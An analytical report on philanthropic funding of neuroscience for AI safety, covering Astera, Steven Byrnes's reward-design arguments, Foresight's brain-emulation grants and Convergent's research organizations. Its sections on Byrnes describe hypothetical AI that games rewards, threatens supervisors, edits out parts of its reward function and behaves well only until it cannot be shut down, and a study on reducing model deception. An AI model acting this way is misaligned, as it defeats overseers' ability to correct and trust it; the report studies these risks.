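McCaleb wants the programme to produce AGI that is "safe, efficient and aligned". Getting from grants to that result takes five steps, and Astera supports some of them much better than others.

| Step | Support that Astera gives | Argued or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI designs lack abilities that brains have | AI struggles to learn continuously, plan far ahead and learn from a few examples | Argued |
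| Neuroscientists can find the principles behind those abilities | Better tools for recording and stimulating neurons; Tsao's earlier findings | Argued, as a bet |
| Engineers can build AI on those principles | George's earlier systems, which handled narrow tasks | Partly argued |
| AI that works like a brain will be easier to understand and better aligned | Similarity to people should make it less alien | Mostly assumed |
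| Developers will adopt the safer design | Open publication; the hope that a clear finding would redirect the field | Assumed |

Astera makes the fullest argument that today's designs are missing something, but that argument has weakened quickly. McCaleb and George told Forbes they doubted that larger transformers would lead to AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which has no connection with Astera, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Although the definition of AGI is debatable, it is now much harder to maintain that the dominant approach can't get there. If it already has, a brain-like design would replace existing AGI rather than be the first route to it. Astera would then have to rely more on the argument for efficiency,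 since the brain runs on about 20 watts. Companies might well switch to a design that costs far less, but they are less likely to switch for safety alone.

The fourth step depends on two meanings of "aligned". McCaleb expects brain-inspired systems to be more naturally aligned with how people "think and perceive", which could make them easier to talk to and to inspect. In AI safety, however, alignment is mainly about goals. An AI could perceive the world much as people do and still not care about them, like the skilled fraudster. Astera needs a further argument about where values come from to get from similar perception to similar values. One of its fellows has spent years on that problem and thinks brain-like AI would be dangerous by default.

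### Steven Byrnes's warning

Steven Byrnes, who proposed editing human social instincts and building them into AI, is a research fellow at Astera, according to his author profile, which lists essays up to the end of August 2026. McCaleb and Astera have funded his research since August 2022, according to *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025). In July 2026, Byrnes included "my own employer Astera" among the groups trying to build AGI "in the maximally terrifying way" in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (Byrnes, 2026).

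Byrnes and McCaleb both think that the brain learns by a different method than today's language models do, and that AI can copy this method. Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they reach AGI as he defines it, although he admitted in December 2025 that they hadn't stopped yet. He thinks someone will eventually work out the brain's method, or reinvent it, whether or not Astera does.

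They disagree about what happens then. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems in *Two subsystems*, a chapter he revised in January 2026. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, and starts out with almost no knowledge. The much smaller Steering Subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the rewards that determine the learner's motives. Copying only the Learning Subsystem would produce a very capable learner with no human motives.

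Programmers would have to code the AI's motives as a reward function. The AI would predict the results of different plans, estimate how much reward each would bring, and choose the plan with the most. Byrnes objects that nobody knows how to write a reward function for the real world that leads to a good outcome when an AI pursues it with great skill. In a student project he cites, an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded winning produced a program for playing a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. The program learned to play moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. An AI that seeks its supervisor's approval could similarly discover that threatening the supervisor works better than being helpful.

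Rewards can also go wrong before the AI has ever received them. In many designs, a part of the reward function that has never been triggered has no effect on what the AI currently wants. An AI clever enough to edit its own code might delete that part because it would have no reason to keep it. This would be like a person removing their capacity for guilt before doing anything wrong.

Engineers now deal with such problems by watching for bad behaviour and correcting it. Byrnes thinks this works only while AI is weak, because a more capable system would foresee that people might switch it off and would behave well until they could no longer do so.

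Humans are an important test of the argument because Byrnes classes the brain as a reinforcement learner that plans, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to innate social drives, and has proposed two that might be worth giving to AI. With *Sympathy Reward*, an agent finds it rewarding when someone it regards as a friend feels good. On its own, this drive could lead to terrible results, since the surest way to make people feel good might be to strap them down and give them heroin. *Approval Reward* makes an agent want the people it admires to think well of it. He argues that in humans this desire grows into pride in being honest, helpful and respectful of other people's wishes, which would discourage drugging people against their will.

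Progress has been slow. Byrnes compared his attempt in 2025 to apply this neuroscience to AI to wading through waist-deep mud. In the following July, Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, described three ways in which his favoured approach could fail:

- The AI might care about the wrong things. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
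- Honesty and helpfulness might depend on some chance of getting caught, which a vastly more powerful AI wouldn't face.
- The AI's desires about how the world should turn out might gradually overwhelm its pride in behaving well.

He went back and forth on the problem of power for a long time, and wrote part of the essay as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist says that people can care what a cartoon character would think of them, even though the character will never catch them doing anything. The pessimist replies that people with unchecked power do start to behave badly. Researchers might find whatever makes human niceness depend on social contact and adjust it in an AI, but so far that is only a hope.

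Byrnes wants to produce draft code for a reward function, along with a matching training environment and a plan for testing them, or else good evidence that no solution exists. This is safety research in the strict sense, because its results would be of little use to someone who only wanted more capable AI. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses his focus on the steering system as a way to learn about alignment. His interest in those circuits is also why he supports connectomics.

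Byrnes makes a strong case that reward design is unsolved. It is less certain that every brain-like AI would be ruthless without a solution, since nobody has built such an AI, and he reports that many other alignment researchers are more optimistic than he is. Even so, his argument is a problem for Astera. He recommends that nobody build AGI of this kind until there is a much better plan for making it friendly, and he thinks it is bad to make such systems more powerful in the meantime, which is what Astera's AGI programme is trying to do.

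The budgets reflect the difference in emphasis. Astera pays the temporary researchers in its residency programme between $125,000 and $250,000 a year. If Byrnes earns a similar amount, his salary is 0.125% to 0.25% of the $100 million a year that the AGI programme would spend on average. McCaleb deserves credit for paying someone to argue that his main project is dangerous, but it would be more reassuring if that project's published research questions also included reward design.

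### Flourish

Flourish, which has $500 million from backers including Jeff Bezos, wants brain-inspired AI for more ordinary reasons. It aims to make AI cheaper to run by reducing its power consumption, and more useful by making it capable of continual learning, which means learning from new experience after its initial training.

Continual learning and efficiency are also two of Astera's main technical aims. Astera differs from companies more in how it organizes its work. George argues that philanthropy suits unsolved research problems better, because a startup has to keep preparing demonstrations to attract its next investors. Astera also intends to publish everything, whereas companies are usually less open.

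Both technical aims could make AI harder to control. An inspector who tests an ordinary model can reasonably expect the same model to be in use a month later, but a model that learns continually may have changed by then. This is why Fellous and colleagues warn of new difficulties in certifying and regulating such models. One of Byrnes's two plans for alignment involves giving an AI good desires and hoping they survive as it learns, and he strongly dislikes how poorly this plan fits with continual learning.

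Lower energy use is a real benefit, but almost anyone could hide an AI that ran on as little power as a light bulb. Training a leading model currently takes an enormous data centre. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors for GPT-6 Astra, and a government could keep track of sites that large. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need far less computing power than most people imagine. If so, many groups could train one, and it would be extremely difficult to monitor them all.

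### Does the money speed up the wrong thing?

Critics could therefore object that the brain-inspired research Astera and Flourish fund does more for capabilities than for safety. A better learning algorithm makes AI more capable as soon as someone uses it, but it makes AI safer only after someone works out what rewards to give the AI, tests the result and persuades other developers to do the same.

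Open publication could help Astera spread a warning that a design is dangerous, but it also makes the problem worse, because a powerful algorithm released under an open licence would be available to every developer at once, including those with no interest in the warning. Astera could avoid much of this risk by publishing brain recordings freely and reviewing new learning algorithms before release, as it promised to do in 2025.

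Supporters of neuroscience for AI safety usually respond with the idea of *differential technology development*, which holds that the order in which technologies arrive matters a great deal. Funders should therefore speed up technologies that reduce risk and avoid speeding up those that add to it. *Cause Area*, an Effective Altruism Forum proposal, applies this idea to neurotechnology. It estimates that the world spends about $20 billion a year on neuroscience, including about $4 billion on devices and other non-drug technologies for the brain and spinal cord, and that almost none of the work has a stated goal of developing risk-reducing technologies first.

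An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 10 years and a reliable way of controlling it in 12, leaving two years of danger. One project brings the AI forward by three years and the control method by two. The AI now arrives in year 7 and the method in year 10, so the dangerous period grows to three years. Another project instead brings only the control method forward, also by two years. The AI and the method then both arrive in year 10, so there is no dangerous period. A funder who counted only progress on safety would rate the two projects equally.

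Mineault and colleagues adopted this approach when they presented their roadmap as "A Differential Path". They answer the objection by arguing that funders can choose. They accept that some ways of copying neural systems could increase risk, and they want well-defined safety goals and evidence to guide the choice of what to copy.

This is a good answer to someone who objects to all NeuroAI, because brain research varies so much. Byrnes's division of the brain suggests a rough rule for telling projects apart. Researchers who study the steering system try to explain why people care about each other, and an AI that cares more isn't necessarily more capable. But almost any AI would become more capable if researchers studying the learning system found out how people learn so quickly. A funder could start with this rule, though it's imperfect. Curiosity, for instance, is a motive, and a more curious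 AI would probably learn more.

By that rule, Astera's AGI programme is on the wrong side because it draws on the neocortex for ways to learn and plan. Tsao's programme is harder to classify because most of it concerns perception and thought, but her team also wants to know how the self acquires motivations, which might help with reward design.

The roadmap's reply is also hard to apply in practice. Mineault and colleagues prefer projects that don't "drastically" increase capabilities, but they give no measure of what counts as drastic. Side effects are hard to foresee too, as Enigma's speed record for training a small language model showed.

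Astera could instead argue that brain-like AI is coming anyway. Byrnes names several other groups pursuing related designs, including AI researcher Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs, which Forbes reports has raised $1 billion. If George had stayed at DeepMind, he would probably have continued similar research there, and less of it might have become public. It may be better for a nonprofit that employs Byrnes to develop brain-like AI first.

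This defence is partly right, but it justifies less than it seems to. Besides moving existing researchers from companies to a nonprofit, Astera is offering a decade of funding to a field that McCaleb considers neglected, and the point of such funding is to speed the field up. If Astera publishes its algorithms, being first also gives it little control over what others do with them. The defence works best for spending that wouldn't happen otherwise and that competitors can't use to make their systems more powerful, which again means research like Byrnes's.

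### What evidence would help

The most useful experiment would compare a brain-inspired system with an equally capable ordinary one, because a more capable system may score higher on a safety test only by being better at everything. Researchers could match the two on ordinary tasks, then measure how well each performs in unfamiliar situations and how well an outsider can predict its mistakes from its internal activity. Clearly better results for the brain-inspired system on those measures would give some support to McCaleb's hope that such systems would be easier to understand. If it only learned faster or used less power, the funding would have improved capabilities rather than safety.

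To test goals separately, researchers could give simulated agents a flawed reward, such as one for appearing to help, and measure how often the agents exploit it. They could then add something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward and repeat the test, varying how powerful the agent is compared with the simulated people and how likely they are to catch it. If the added rewards reduced cheating only until the agent became powerful, that would confirm Byrnes's fear. A lasting reduction would be encouraging, although a weak agent in a simulation can't show how a far more capable one would behave in the world.

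Astera could provide some evidence without running experiments by publishing how much it spends on reward design, what result would make it slow down or stop, and who decides whether an algorithm is too dangerous to release. Outsiders can also watch who uses its work. If AI companies adopt its learning methods within months while few people read its research on motivation, the programme will have sped up AI capabilities.

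## The Foresight Institute's small grants

Amaranth and Astera have each backed a few large teams that they picked themselves. The Foresight Institute, founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, lets anyone apply and spreads much less money over many projects. Its AI safety programme funds neurotechnology and other subjects, such as computer security and cooperation between AI systems. Grants have typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000, and $300,000 is 1% of what Amaranth gave Enigma.

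### Many small bets

Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) describes how the programme chose projects that year. Reviewers first checked that each application was within scope. In the next stage, at least three technical advisers assessed the application and Foresight interviewed the applicant for 15 minutes. Applicants had to explain how their work would reduce existential risks from AI (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and what they could deliver within one to three years. Foresight excluded general alignment research because many other funders already support it.

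Small grants make sense when nobody knows which idea will work. If each of 20 projects has an independent 5% chance of finding something important, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%. But if all 20 rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will fail together. In an early appeal for donations, the Foresight Institute listed a shared mistake of this kind as one of the two most likely ways for its programme to fail. The areas it had chosen might matter little for AI safety, in which case even successful projects would achieve little.

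The grants were also small because Foresight was short of money. In the months after the programme's launch in August 2023, Foresight gave 10 projects a total of $440,000, although it thought they could have made good use of $2.4 million. It turned down another 12 applications that it considered worth funding.

The average grant in that round, $44,000, can pay for a simulation, a review of the evidence or a first test of a microscope, but not for a brain-wide dataset. So a grantee whose idea works will usually then need a larger funder.

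### Whole brain emulation

Foresight's first call for proposals emphasized *whole brain emulation*, which means copying a brain's function into software so closely that the software thinks and behaves as the brain would. Rao (2024) calls the two main approaches "hi-fi" and "lo-fi" in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*.

In the hi-fi approach, scientists would map a brain's cells and connections, turn the map into a working model, and run the model in a virtual environment. Randal Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, calls the middle step the "translation challenge". He wants researchers to start with simple systems they already understand, so they can check whether the translation is correct.

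In the lo-fi approach, scientists would skip most of the biology and train an AI model on recordings of behaviour, brain activity or both. At the extreme, they might film an animal throughout its life and train a model to act like it without using any brain data.

The safety argument is that an emulation of a person would start out with that person's values. Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford told the workshop that nobody would then have to specify an AI's initial values, which is the problem Byrnes thinks is unsolved for brain-like AI. A complete copy would include the circuits that make people care about each other, even if nobody understood how those circuits work. If emulations arrived early enough, they might compete with a dangerous AGI or help people control it. This argument is stronger than the one for AI that only borrows the brain's learning methods, but it depends on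 making a very good copy.

That requirement is a serious problem for the lo-fi approach. A model trained on recordings of a kind person's ordinary life might be kind only in situations that resemble the recordings. An emulation would face situations that no human has faced, such as meeting a thousand copies of itself. Workshop participants listed poor performance in unfamiliar conditions among the risks. The lo-fi approach is more likely to produce something soon, but there is less reason to trust the result.

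Even a perfect copy might not keep its values. Avramidou pointed out that natural selection could act on emulations. If some were more willing than others to copy themselves, their values would spread, whether or not those values were good for people. She thinks people could shape the environment to favour cooperation. Operators could also edit emulations, for example to remove cruelty, and the participants counted ease of modification as a benefit of the lo-fi approach. But anyone able to make such edits could probably also remove an emulation's conscience.

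An emulation might also be conscious, in which case switching it off or running it through thousands of unpleasant safety tests could be a grave wrong. The participants listed suffering on a vast scale among the risks. Ordinary AI models may also raise the question of consciousness, but it is harder to dismiss for a close copy of a human brain.

Then there is the question of time. The participants produced rough estimates for several approaches:

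| Approach | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi human emulation | $2–4 billion | About 10 years |
| Lo-fi human emulation | $1–2 billion | 7 years |
| Lo-fi mouse emulation | $20 million or more | 4 years |
| Brain-computer interfaces that enhance people | Over $1 billion | More than 5 years |
| AI with prosocial traits modelled on people's | $1 million for initial work | 3 years |

Not all participants agreed on these figures, and the group working on lo-fi emulation thought a comprehensive human model could take 20 years. Even on the seven-year estimate, a project that started in May 2024 with full funding would have taken until 2031. OpenAI's president already believes his company has built AGI, so a human emulation now seems very unlikely to arrive first. Supporters can still hope that AI will speed up the work, or that emulations will be useful later. The last approach in the table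 needs no brain map and is the only one whose initial work a programme of Foresight's size could fund alone.

### Workshops and a proposed prize

Those estimates come from a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, in May 2024. More than 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders heard short talks, voted on approaches and formed groups to design projects. Jed McCaleb attended, as did Patrick Mineault, Joanne Peng and Andrew Payne, who helped write the 2024 roadmap. Foresight held another neurotechnology workshop in October 2025. According to Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology*, the institute also supports seven early-career fellows in the field each year.

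The meetings may matter as much as the grants. If a talk persuaded a donor like McCaleb to move 5% of his $1 billion AGI programme into safety research, that would be $50 million, about ten years of Foresight's grants for all subjects at their 2025 peak. This kind of influence is almost impossible to measure, and an organizer can easily overestimate it.

At the time of the 2024 workshop, Foresight was also proposing a $20 million programme of fast grants and a grand prize for whole brain emulation. It announced a separate $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. By the end of that year it had an endowment of $2.03 million for emulation, about a tenth of the proposed sum, according to its *Audited Financial Statements 2024* (2026). Foresight's 2026 calls for proposals mention neither prize.

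### How the programme changed

Foresight has changed the purpose and size of the programme several times in three years.

| Date | Place of neurotechnology | Planned grants for all subjects |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Emulation and brain-computer interfaces, to produce "human-aligned software intelligence" | About $1 million a year |
| November 2024 | Neurotechnology "to integrate with or compete against AGI" | $1.5–2 million a year |
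| 2025 | The same heading, later "Neurotechnology for Safe AI" | $4.5–5.5 million a year |
| Mid-2026 | One of seven subjects at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin | About $3 million a year |
| Autumn 2026 | Mainly whole brain emulation, under "AI-first science" | Not stated |

The 2024 heading covered both the hope that people might "integrate" with AGI through brain-computer interfaces that let them think faster or supervise AI more closely, and the hope that emulations might "compete" with it. Jan Kirchner, then at OpenAI, warned the workshop that people with a direct connection to AI could still be at risk. Participants also worried that cleverer people might build unsafe AGI sooner.

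In 2025, the Foresight Institute narrowed the subject to four kinds of work. It still wanted lo-fi emulations and brain-computer interfaces, but also asked for AI models fine-tuned on brain data and for tools from neuroscience that make AI easier to understand. This change was sensible because researchers can try the latter two on existing AI models without waiting for a brain map. Later that year, the institute announced that the neurotechnology grant was changing focus and that the third-quarter round would fund only a few exceptional projects.

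In November, Foresight Institute's *We are launching new AI Nodes in San Francisco & Berlin* set out the new plan. The "nodes" are hubs that offer grants, office space and computing power. Foresight now prioritizes people who will work at a hub in person and projects that use AI as their main tool. It says it worries that computing power, talent and decisions about AI are becoming concentrated in too few hands.

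These rules favour software projects. A programmer can train a model of mouse behaviour in a San Francisco office, but someone has to keep the mice and run the microscopes elsewhere. Foresight had earlier funded a project on silicon nanoparticles that would let researchers image deeper into living brains, and a team like that would gain little from office space and computing power.

The largest typical grant also fell, from over $300,000 to $100,000. In mid-2026, Foresight wrote in *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* that it cared about neurotechnology specifically because it might improve "humanity's defensive position as AI advances". Neurotechnology applicants still had to meet AI safety criteria, although Foresight exempted applicants in longevity and nanotechnology.

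By the autumn, Foresight had moved emulation into the same group as those two subjects. A newer version of its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* describes the group as work that "a good AI transition makes possible", which suggests that emulation is more a benefit of safe AI than a way to achieve it. Yet Foresight's *AI-first science* lists uses for emulation in medicine, digital longevity and space exploration, then still presents it as a promising alternative to misaligned AI. Foresight may believe both, but a grant for cheaper brain mapping under this call is harder to count as AI safety funding than the same grant would have been in 2023.

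Applications closed on 31 October 2026, and Foresight expects to take about three months to review them. Typical grants will be between $30,000 and $100,000, and grantees must publish their code, data and other outputs openly. That rule is good for a brain-mapping method but would be troubling for an emulation of a particular person, since anyone could then copy that person and do what they liked with the copies.

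### What Foresight has paid

Foresight spent $1.52 million on its whole AI safety programme in 2024 and planned $4.5–5.5 million for 2025. At the end of 2024, it had only $1.42 million that donors had set aside for AI safety, so it would have needed at least $3 million more from new donations or its general funds to meet the plan.

Like Amaranth and Astera, Foresight relies heavily on cryptocurrency. Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*, a copy of the institute's 2024 tax filing, lists one non-cash gift of $4.49 million, almost half of the year's revenue. The audited accounts list cryptocurrency gifts of about that value for AI safety and the endowment.

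The exact amount that went to neurotechnology is unclear. The filing lists $100,000 for the University of Pennsylvania and $50,000 for Neurotrust, both also listed among Foresight's neurotechnology grantees. Together they received about 10% of the $1.47 million Foresight granted that year. However, the university's grant may have been for another subject. The true share could also be much higher, because $596,000 went abroad and several neurotechnology grantees work in Britain and Japan.

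### What the grantees produced

Foresight's grantee lists don't give amounts or results, so there is no reliable count of how many neurotechnology grants have led to publications. An earlier Foresight call describes eight projects in some detail, and at least three match published work.

Foresight confirms that it funded one of these publications, a survey of brain emulation titled *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). The survey, whose data are public, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. If so, even a small grant could noticeably change the field by bringing in a few more. According to the original project description, the survey would cover emulation's "societal implications", but the finished version leaves out ethics, social questions and consciousness. A funder could use it to judge whether emulation is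 feasible, but would need other sources to judge whether emulation would be safe.

Logan Collins of Washington University in St. Louis asked for money to develop a new way to map brains. His method would combine expansion microscopy, which swells brain tissue to move tiny structures further apart, with X-ray images that a computer assembles into a three-dimensional picture. He told the 2024 workshop that it might image all the connections in a human brain within a year of continuous scanning. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) gives a more cautious assessment. It compares the speed and resolution of several methods and concludes that mouse connectomes could soon be within reach, while human ones remain distant. The link between brain mapping and AI safety is indirect here, since Collins hopes that connectomes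 will help explain empathy and motivation, and that AI designers will then use the explanation.

A third project, on *self-other overlap*, applies much more directly to making AI safer. Self-other overlap is the extent to which a mind represents itself and others in similar ways. Some neuroscientists think it underlies empathy in people, and studies have found that altruists lie less when a lie would hurt someone. The project aimed to test whether increasing the overlap in AI systems would make them less deceptive. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method for increasing it during fine-tuning. Researchers give a model pairs of similar inputs, one about itself and one about someone else, and penalize it for differences in how it processes them internally. They tested the method on a language model task and on simulated agents that learn from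 rewards.

The method needs no brain recordings, and developers can try it on models they already have. But a helpful assistant has to track how its user's knowledge and goals differ from its own, and too much overlap might blur that distinction. A model might also learn to treat the training examples alike and still deceive people in other situations. Researchers can only discover this by testing the model on kinds of deception they left out of the training.

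Catalin Mitelut's project on lo-fi emulation may be the most direct test of Foresight's original idea. Mitelut, who was at New York University and the University of Basel, proposed to model rodents from detailed recordings of their behaviour and to develop a kind of Turing test for the copies. In the original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging written messages. Mitelut also planned to study what the modelled animals value and to attack the models with inputs designed to make them fail. The attacks are the most relevant part for safety, because if a copied rodent stops behaving like the original when someone tries to confuse it, there is little reason to expect a copied person to keep human values under pressure.

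## Convergent Research and the focused research organization

Adam Marblestone, Anastasia Gamick and Tom Kalil founded Convergent Research, a US nonprofit, in 2021 to create focused research organizations (FROs) for projects that need engineers and several years of work. An FRO could, for example, turn a Foresight grantee's new microscope into a tool other laboratories can rely on. E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech, which both received money from James Fickel, began as Convergent FROs.

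### Between a laboratory and a company

In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick use DNA sequencing as their example of what a good tool can do. Over two decades, the cost of reading a million letters of DNA fell from more than $5,000 to less than a cent, and scientists found many uses for cheap sequencing that its developers had never considered. The two founders think other fields lack similarly important tools because no existing institution has a good reason to build them.

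Universities reward papers and companies need something to sell, so neither suits a team of 20 engineers building a free tool. A free dataset would also help a company's competitors as much as its customers. National laboratories can afford large projects but are slow to start them.

The idea for FROs came from people who were trying to map brains. Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and Andrew Payne worked in Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, where they found that medium-sized engineering projects had no natural funder, according to MIT (2025). Rodriques argued at the end of his 2019 doctoral thesis for a new kind of nonprofit, organized like a company. During a fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organization, Marblestone interviewed scientists in dozens of other fields, who described the same gap. An essay by Marblestone and Rodriques then attracted donors. Kalil,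 a former US technology official, was by then at Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. One of the first two FROs was E11 Bio, which Payne leads and which works on brain mapping.

The history of sequencing also gives some support to a rival approach, in which a government creates a market for research tools and companies build them. Marblestone told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that the first human genome cost about $3 billion. The US government's genome institute then got companies to compete on price, and the cost fell roughly a million-fold in ten years. An FRO makes more sense before there is a market, or when a company would want to keep the results to itself.

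### From bottleneck to handover

Convergent looks for projects by interviewing scientists, holding workshops and commissioning papers. It prefers basic tools that would make many later inventions possible. Marblestone and Gamick estimate that 100 to 200 gaps would suit an FRO. At the usual $20–50 million each, filling them all would cost $2–10 billion.

Most ideas don't qualify as FROs. Convergent Research's *Get involved* rules out both startup ideas whose founders merely want a donor and projects that an academic laboratory could do with more money. Convergent has also rejected three or four possible FROs because they seemed too dangerous. For its first British FROs, it reviewed nearly 100 applications, gave five teams a six-month residency, and launched two.

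Convergent doesn't fund FROs directly, so the next step is to find a donor. Someone who gives at least $10 million can "anchor" a new FRO, and others can join with $1 million or more, sometimes on condition that the team makes adequate progress. The founders write a detailed technical proposal, which outside experts review. If no wealthy donor cares about a tool that AI safety researchers need, Convergent's process won't produce it, even if the tool is scientifically important.

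An FRO usually employs 10 to 30 people for three to seven years. It can't offer tenure or valuable shares, but Convergent has still recruited former department chairs and founders of corporate laboratories. An FRO with 20 staff and $35 million for five years has only $350,000 per person per year to cover salaries, equipment, materials and rent. Marblestone and Gamick say that FROs struggle to compete with large technology companies for some of the best-paid specialists.

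Convergent originally modelled its milestones on those of the US defence research agency DARPA, which writes numerical targets into contracts. Research kept departing from the plan, so FROs now have a fixed long-term goal, some points at which they must decide whether to continue, and short-term goals that they revise several times a year. This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but it makes an FRO harder to judge, since a team can replace a target it was going to miss. External reviewers check progress, and Convergent sits on the FROs' boards. But Convergent also helps its FROs raise money, so a sceptical donor would want to see the external reviews.

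FROs are supposed to release data, software and materials as they go, often through preprints because journals are too slow. Rodriques has seen founders with secure funding assume they can ignore publication and donors. He considers this a serious mistake because it deprives them of criticism.

When its term ends, an FRO can become a lasting nonprofit, join a larger government project, or license its technology to a company. Convergent promises that academics and nonprofits will keep free use of the FRO's intellectual property for research, whichever path it takes. This matters most for datasets, which remain useful as long as someone keeps a copy online. Software and microscopes also need people to maintain them, and a free licence doesn't fund that work.

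### Checking the $400 million

*Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* (2026), published in the newsletter Neurotech Futures, overstates the typical starting budget of an FRO at $50–100 million. It also says that Convergent has "invested $400 million into a dozen FROs". That total is about right, but most of the money came from others.

Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million "secured" from more than 30 donors since 2021 for almost a dozen FROs. This may include pledges, so it is best treated as money committed; how much the FROs have spent is unknown. Convergent's *About Focused Research Organizations* puts the initial grant for each FRO at $20–50 million, which fits the average of about $33 million if $400 million is divided among twelve FROs. Initial grants of $50–100 million each would have required $600 million to $1.2 billion for twelve FROs.

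Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States before it added two in Britain in April 2026, according to ARIA's *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026). ARIA, a British government research agency, gave the two British FROs £21 million. ARIA isn't on Convergent's list of donors, so the $400 million may not include that funding.

The list includes the Amaranth Foundation, the Foresight Institute and, separately, James Fickel. His gifts to E11 Bio and Forest are therefore probably counted in both Amaranth's total and Convergent's.

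### The FROs that work on the brain

Four of the twelve FROs work on the brain or mind.

| FRO | Founded | What it is building | Main uses it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E11 Bio | 2021 | Cheaper maps of mammalian brain circuits | Brain science, treatments, brain-inspired AI and AI safety |
| Forest Neurotech | 2023 | Ultrasound devices that image and stimulate the brain | Diagnosing and treating brain disorders |
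| CHI-FRO | 2023 | Software models of the human mind | Mental health, education, economics and more human-like AI |
| Meridial | 2026 | A microscope that follows connections in living brains | Brain research and drug testing |

Convergent doesn't publish a budget for each FRO, so the share for brain research can only be estimated. If E11 Bio, Forest and CHI-FRO each received the usual $20–50 million, together they received $60–150 million, or 15% to 38% of the $400 million. ARIA gave Meridial another £14 million. The only large gift to Forest with a published amount is $14 million from Eric Schmidt, which Convergent announced in March 2024.

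Little of this money is for AI safety. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists four goals, the last of which covers both AI safety and brain-inspired AI. CHI-FRO hopes to produce AI that is "better for humans", which could include safety but could also mean a more helpful tutor.

Convergent's mission is broader, and most of it does not depend on neuroscience being useful for AI safety. Its other FROs work on microbes, drugs, immune memory, proteins, ocean carbon removal, astronomy, ecosystems and mathematics. Marblestone and Gamick list controlling AI systems among the urgent problems Convergent is investigating, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and the protection of coral reefs. One team in the British residency was working on hardware that could help govern AI, which is unrelated to the brain.

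### Marblestone's own case

In his essay for Asterisk, Marblestone, who used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, divides AI research into three parts: the architecture of a network, the rule by which it learns, and the signals that determine what it learns. He thinks engineers have largely mastered the first two but still rely on very simple signals, such as a score for predicting the next word. Evolution may have given the brain a large set of specialized signals, including some through which people learn to care about each other.

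He builds on Steven Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and a mostly hardwired part that steers it. One puzzle for this theory is how hardwired circuits can make someone ashamed of a mistake in front of a famous scientist when those circuits have no concept of a scientist. Byrnes's answer is that the brain contains many learned predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Marblestone explained them to Patel with the example of a spider:

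1. Something small and dark runs towards a person. The hardwired circuits, which have their own crude form of vision, trigger a flinch and a negative reward.
2. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch just before it happens, using everything the cortex knows at that moment.
3. The cortex's concept of a spider is often active before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on it.
4. Later, someone tells the person that there is a spider on their back. They can't see it, but the concept becomes active, the predictor responds, and the hardwired circuits react to the prediction.

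Friendship and shame could work the same way, with innate responses to faces or voices in place of the flinch. Byrnes hopes to build these responses into AI.

Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He takes this as a sign that evolution stored detailed instructions there. The evidence is suggestive, but these regions also manage hunger, body temperature and hormones, which might need many cell types anyway.

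Songbirds provide better support for Byrnes's theory. A young bird memorizes an older bird's song, and as it practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory. The reward therefore depends on something the bird has learned, as the theory requires. Copying a song is still very different from caring about a stranger, and Marblestone admits that testing the theory without better brain maps would be "something of a fishing expedition".

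This is why he wants connectomes. He hopes to describe the brain as an engineer describes an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rule and training signals. He doesn't expect a wiring diagram to explain how the brain recognizes the Golden Gate Bridge. Different theories of learning imply different wiring, so a connectome could rule out some of them. It could also settle many basic questions at once, such as how many kinds of dopamine signal the brain uses, without a separate experiment for each.

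Patel objected that interpretability researchers are already learning how AI models represent such things without a brain map. Marblestone replied that nobody can inspect a brain-like AI that doesn't exist yet. His answer is fair if such an AI is coming, because its designers would have to choose its rewards before they could inspect it, but it is much weaker if language models reach AGI first. Marblestone accepts this, and writes in Asterisk that Byrnes's theory would then have little relevance to AI safety. He also warns that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to a superintelligence.

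The biggest problem is the time available. When he spoke to Patel, Marblestone thought transformative AI might be about ten years away, and he conceded that connectomes would be of little practical use if it came by around 2027. His estimate rested partly on a feeling that AI should become more brain-like before it became so powerful. Language models have continued to improve rapidly without becoming much more brain-like, so that feeling is now a poor reason to expect ten more years.

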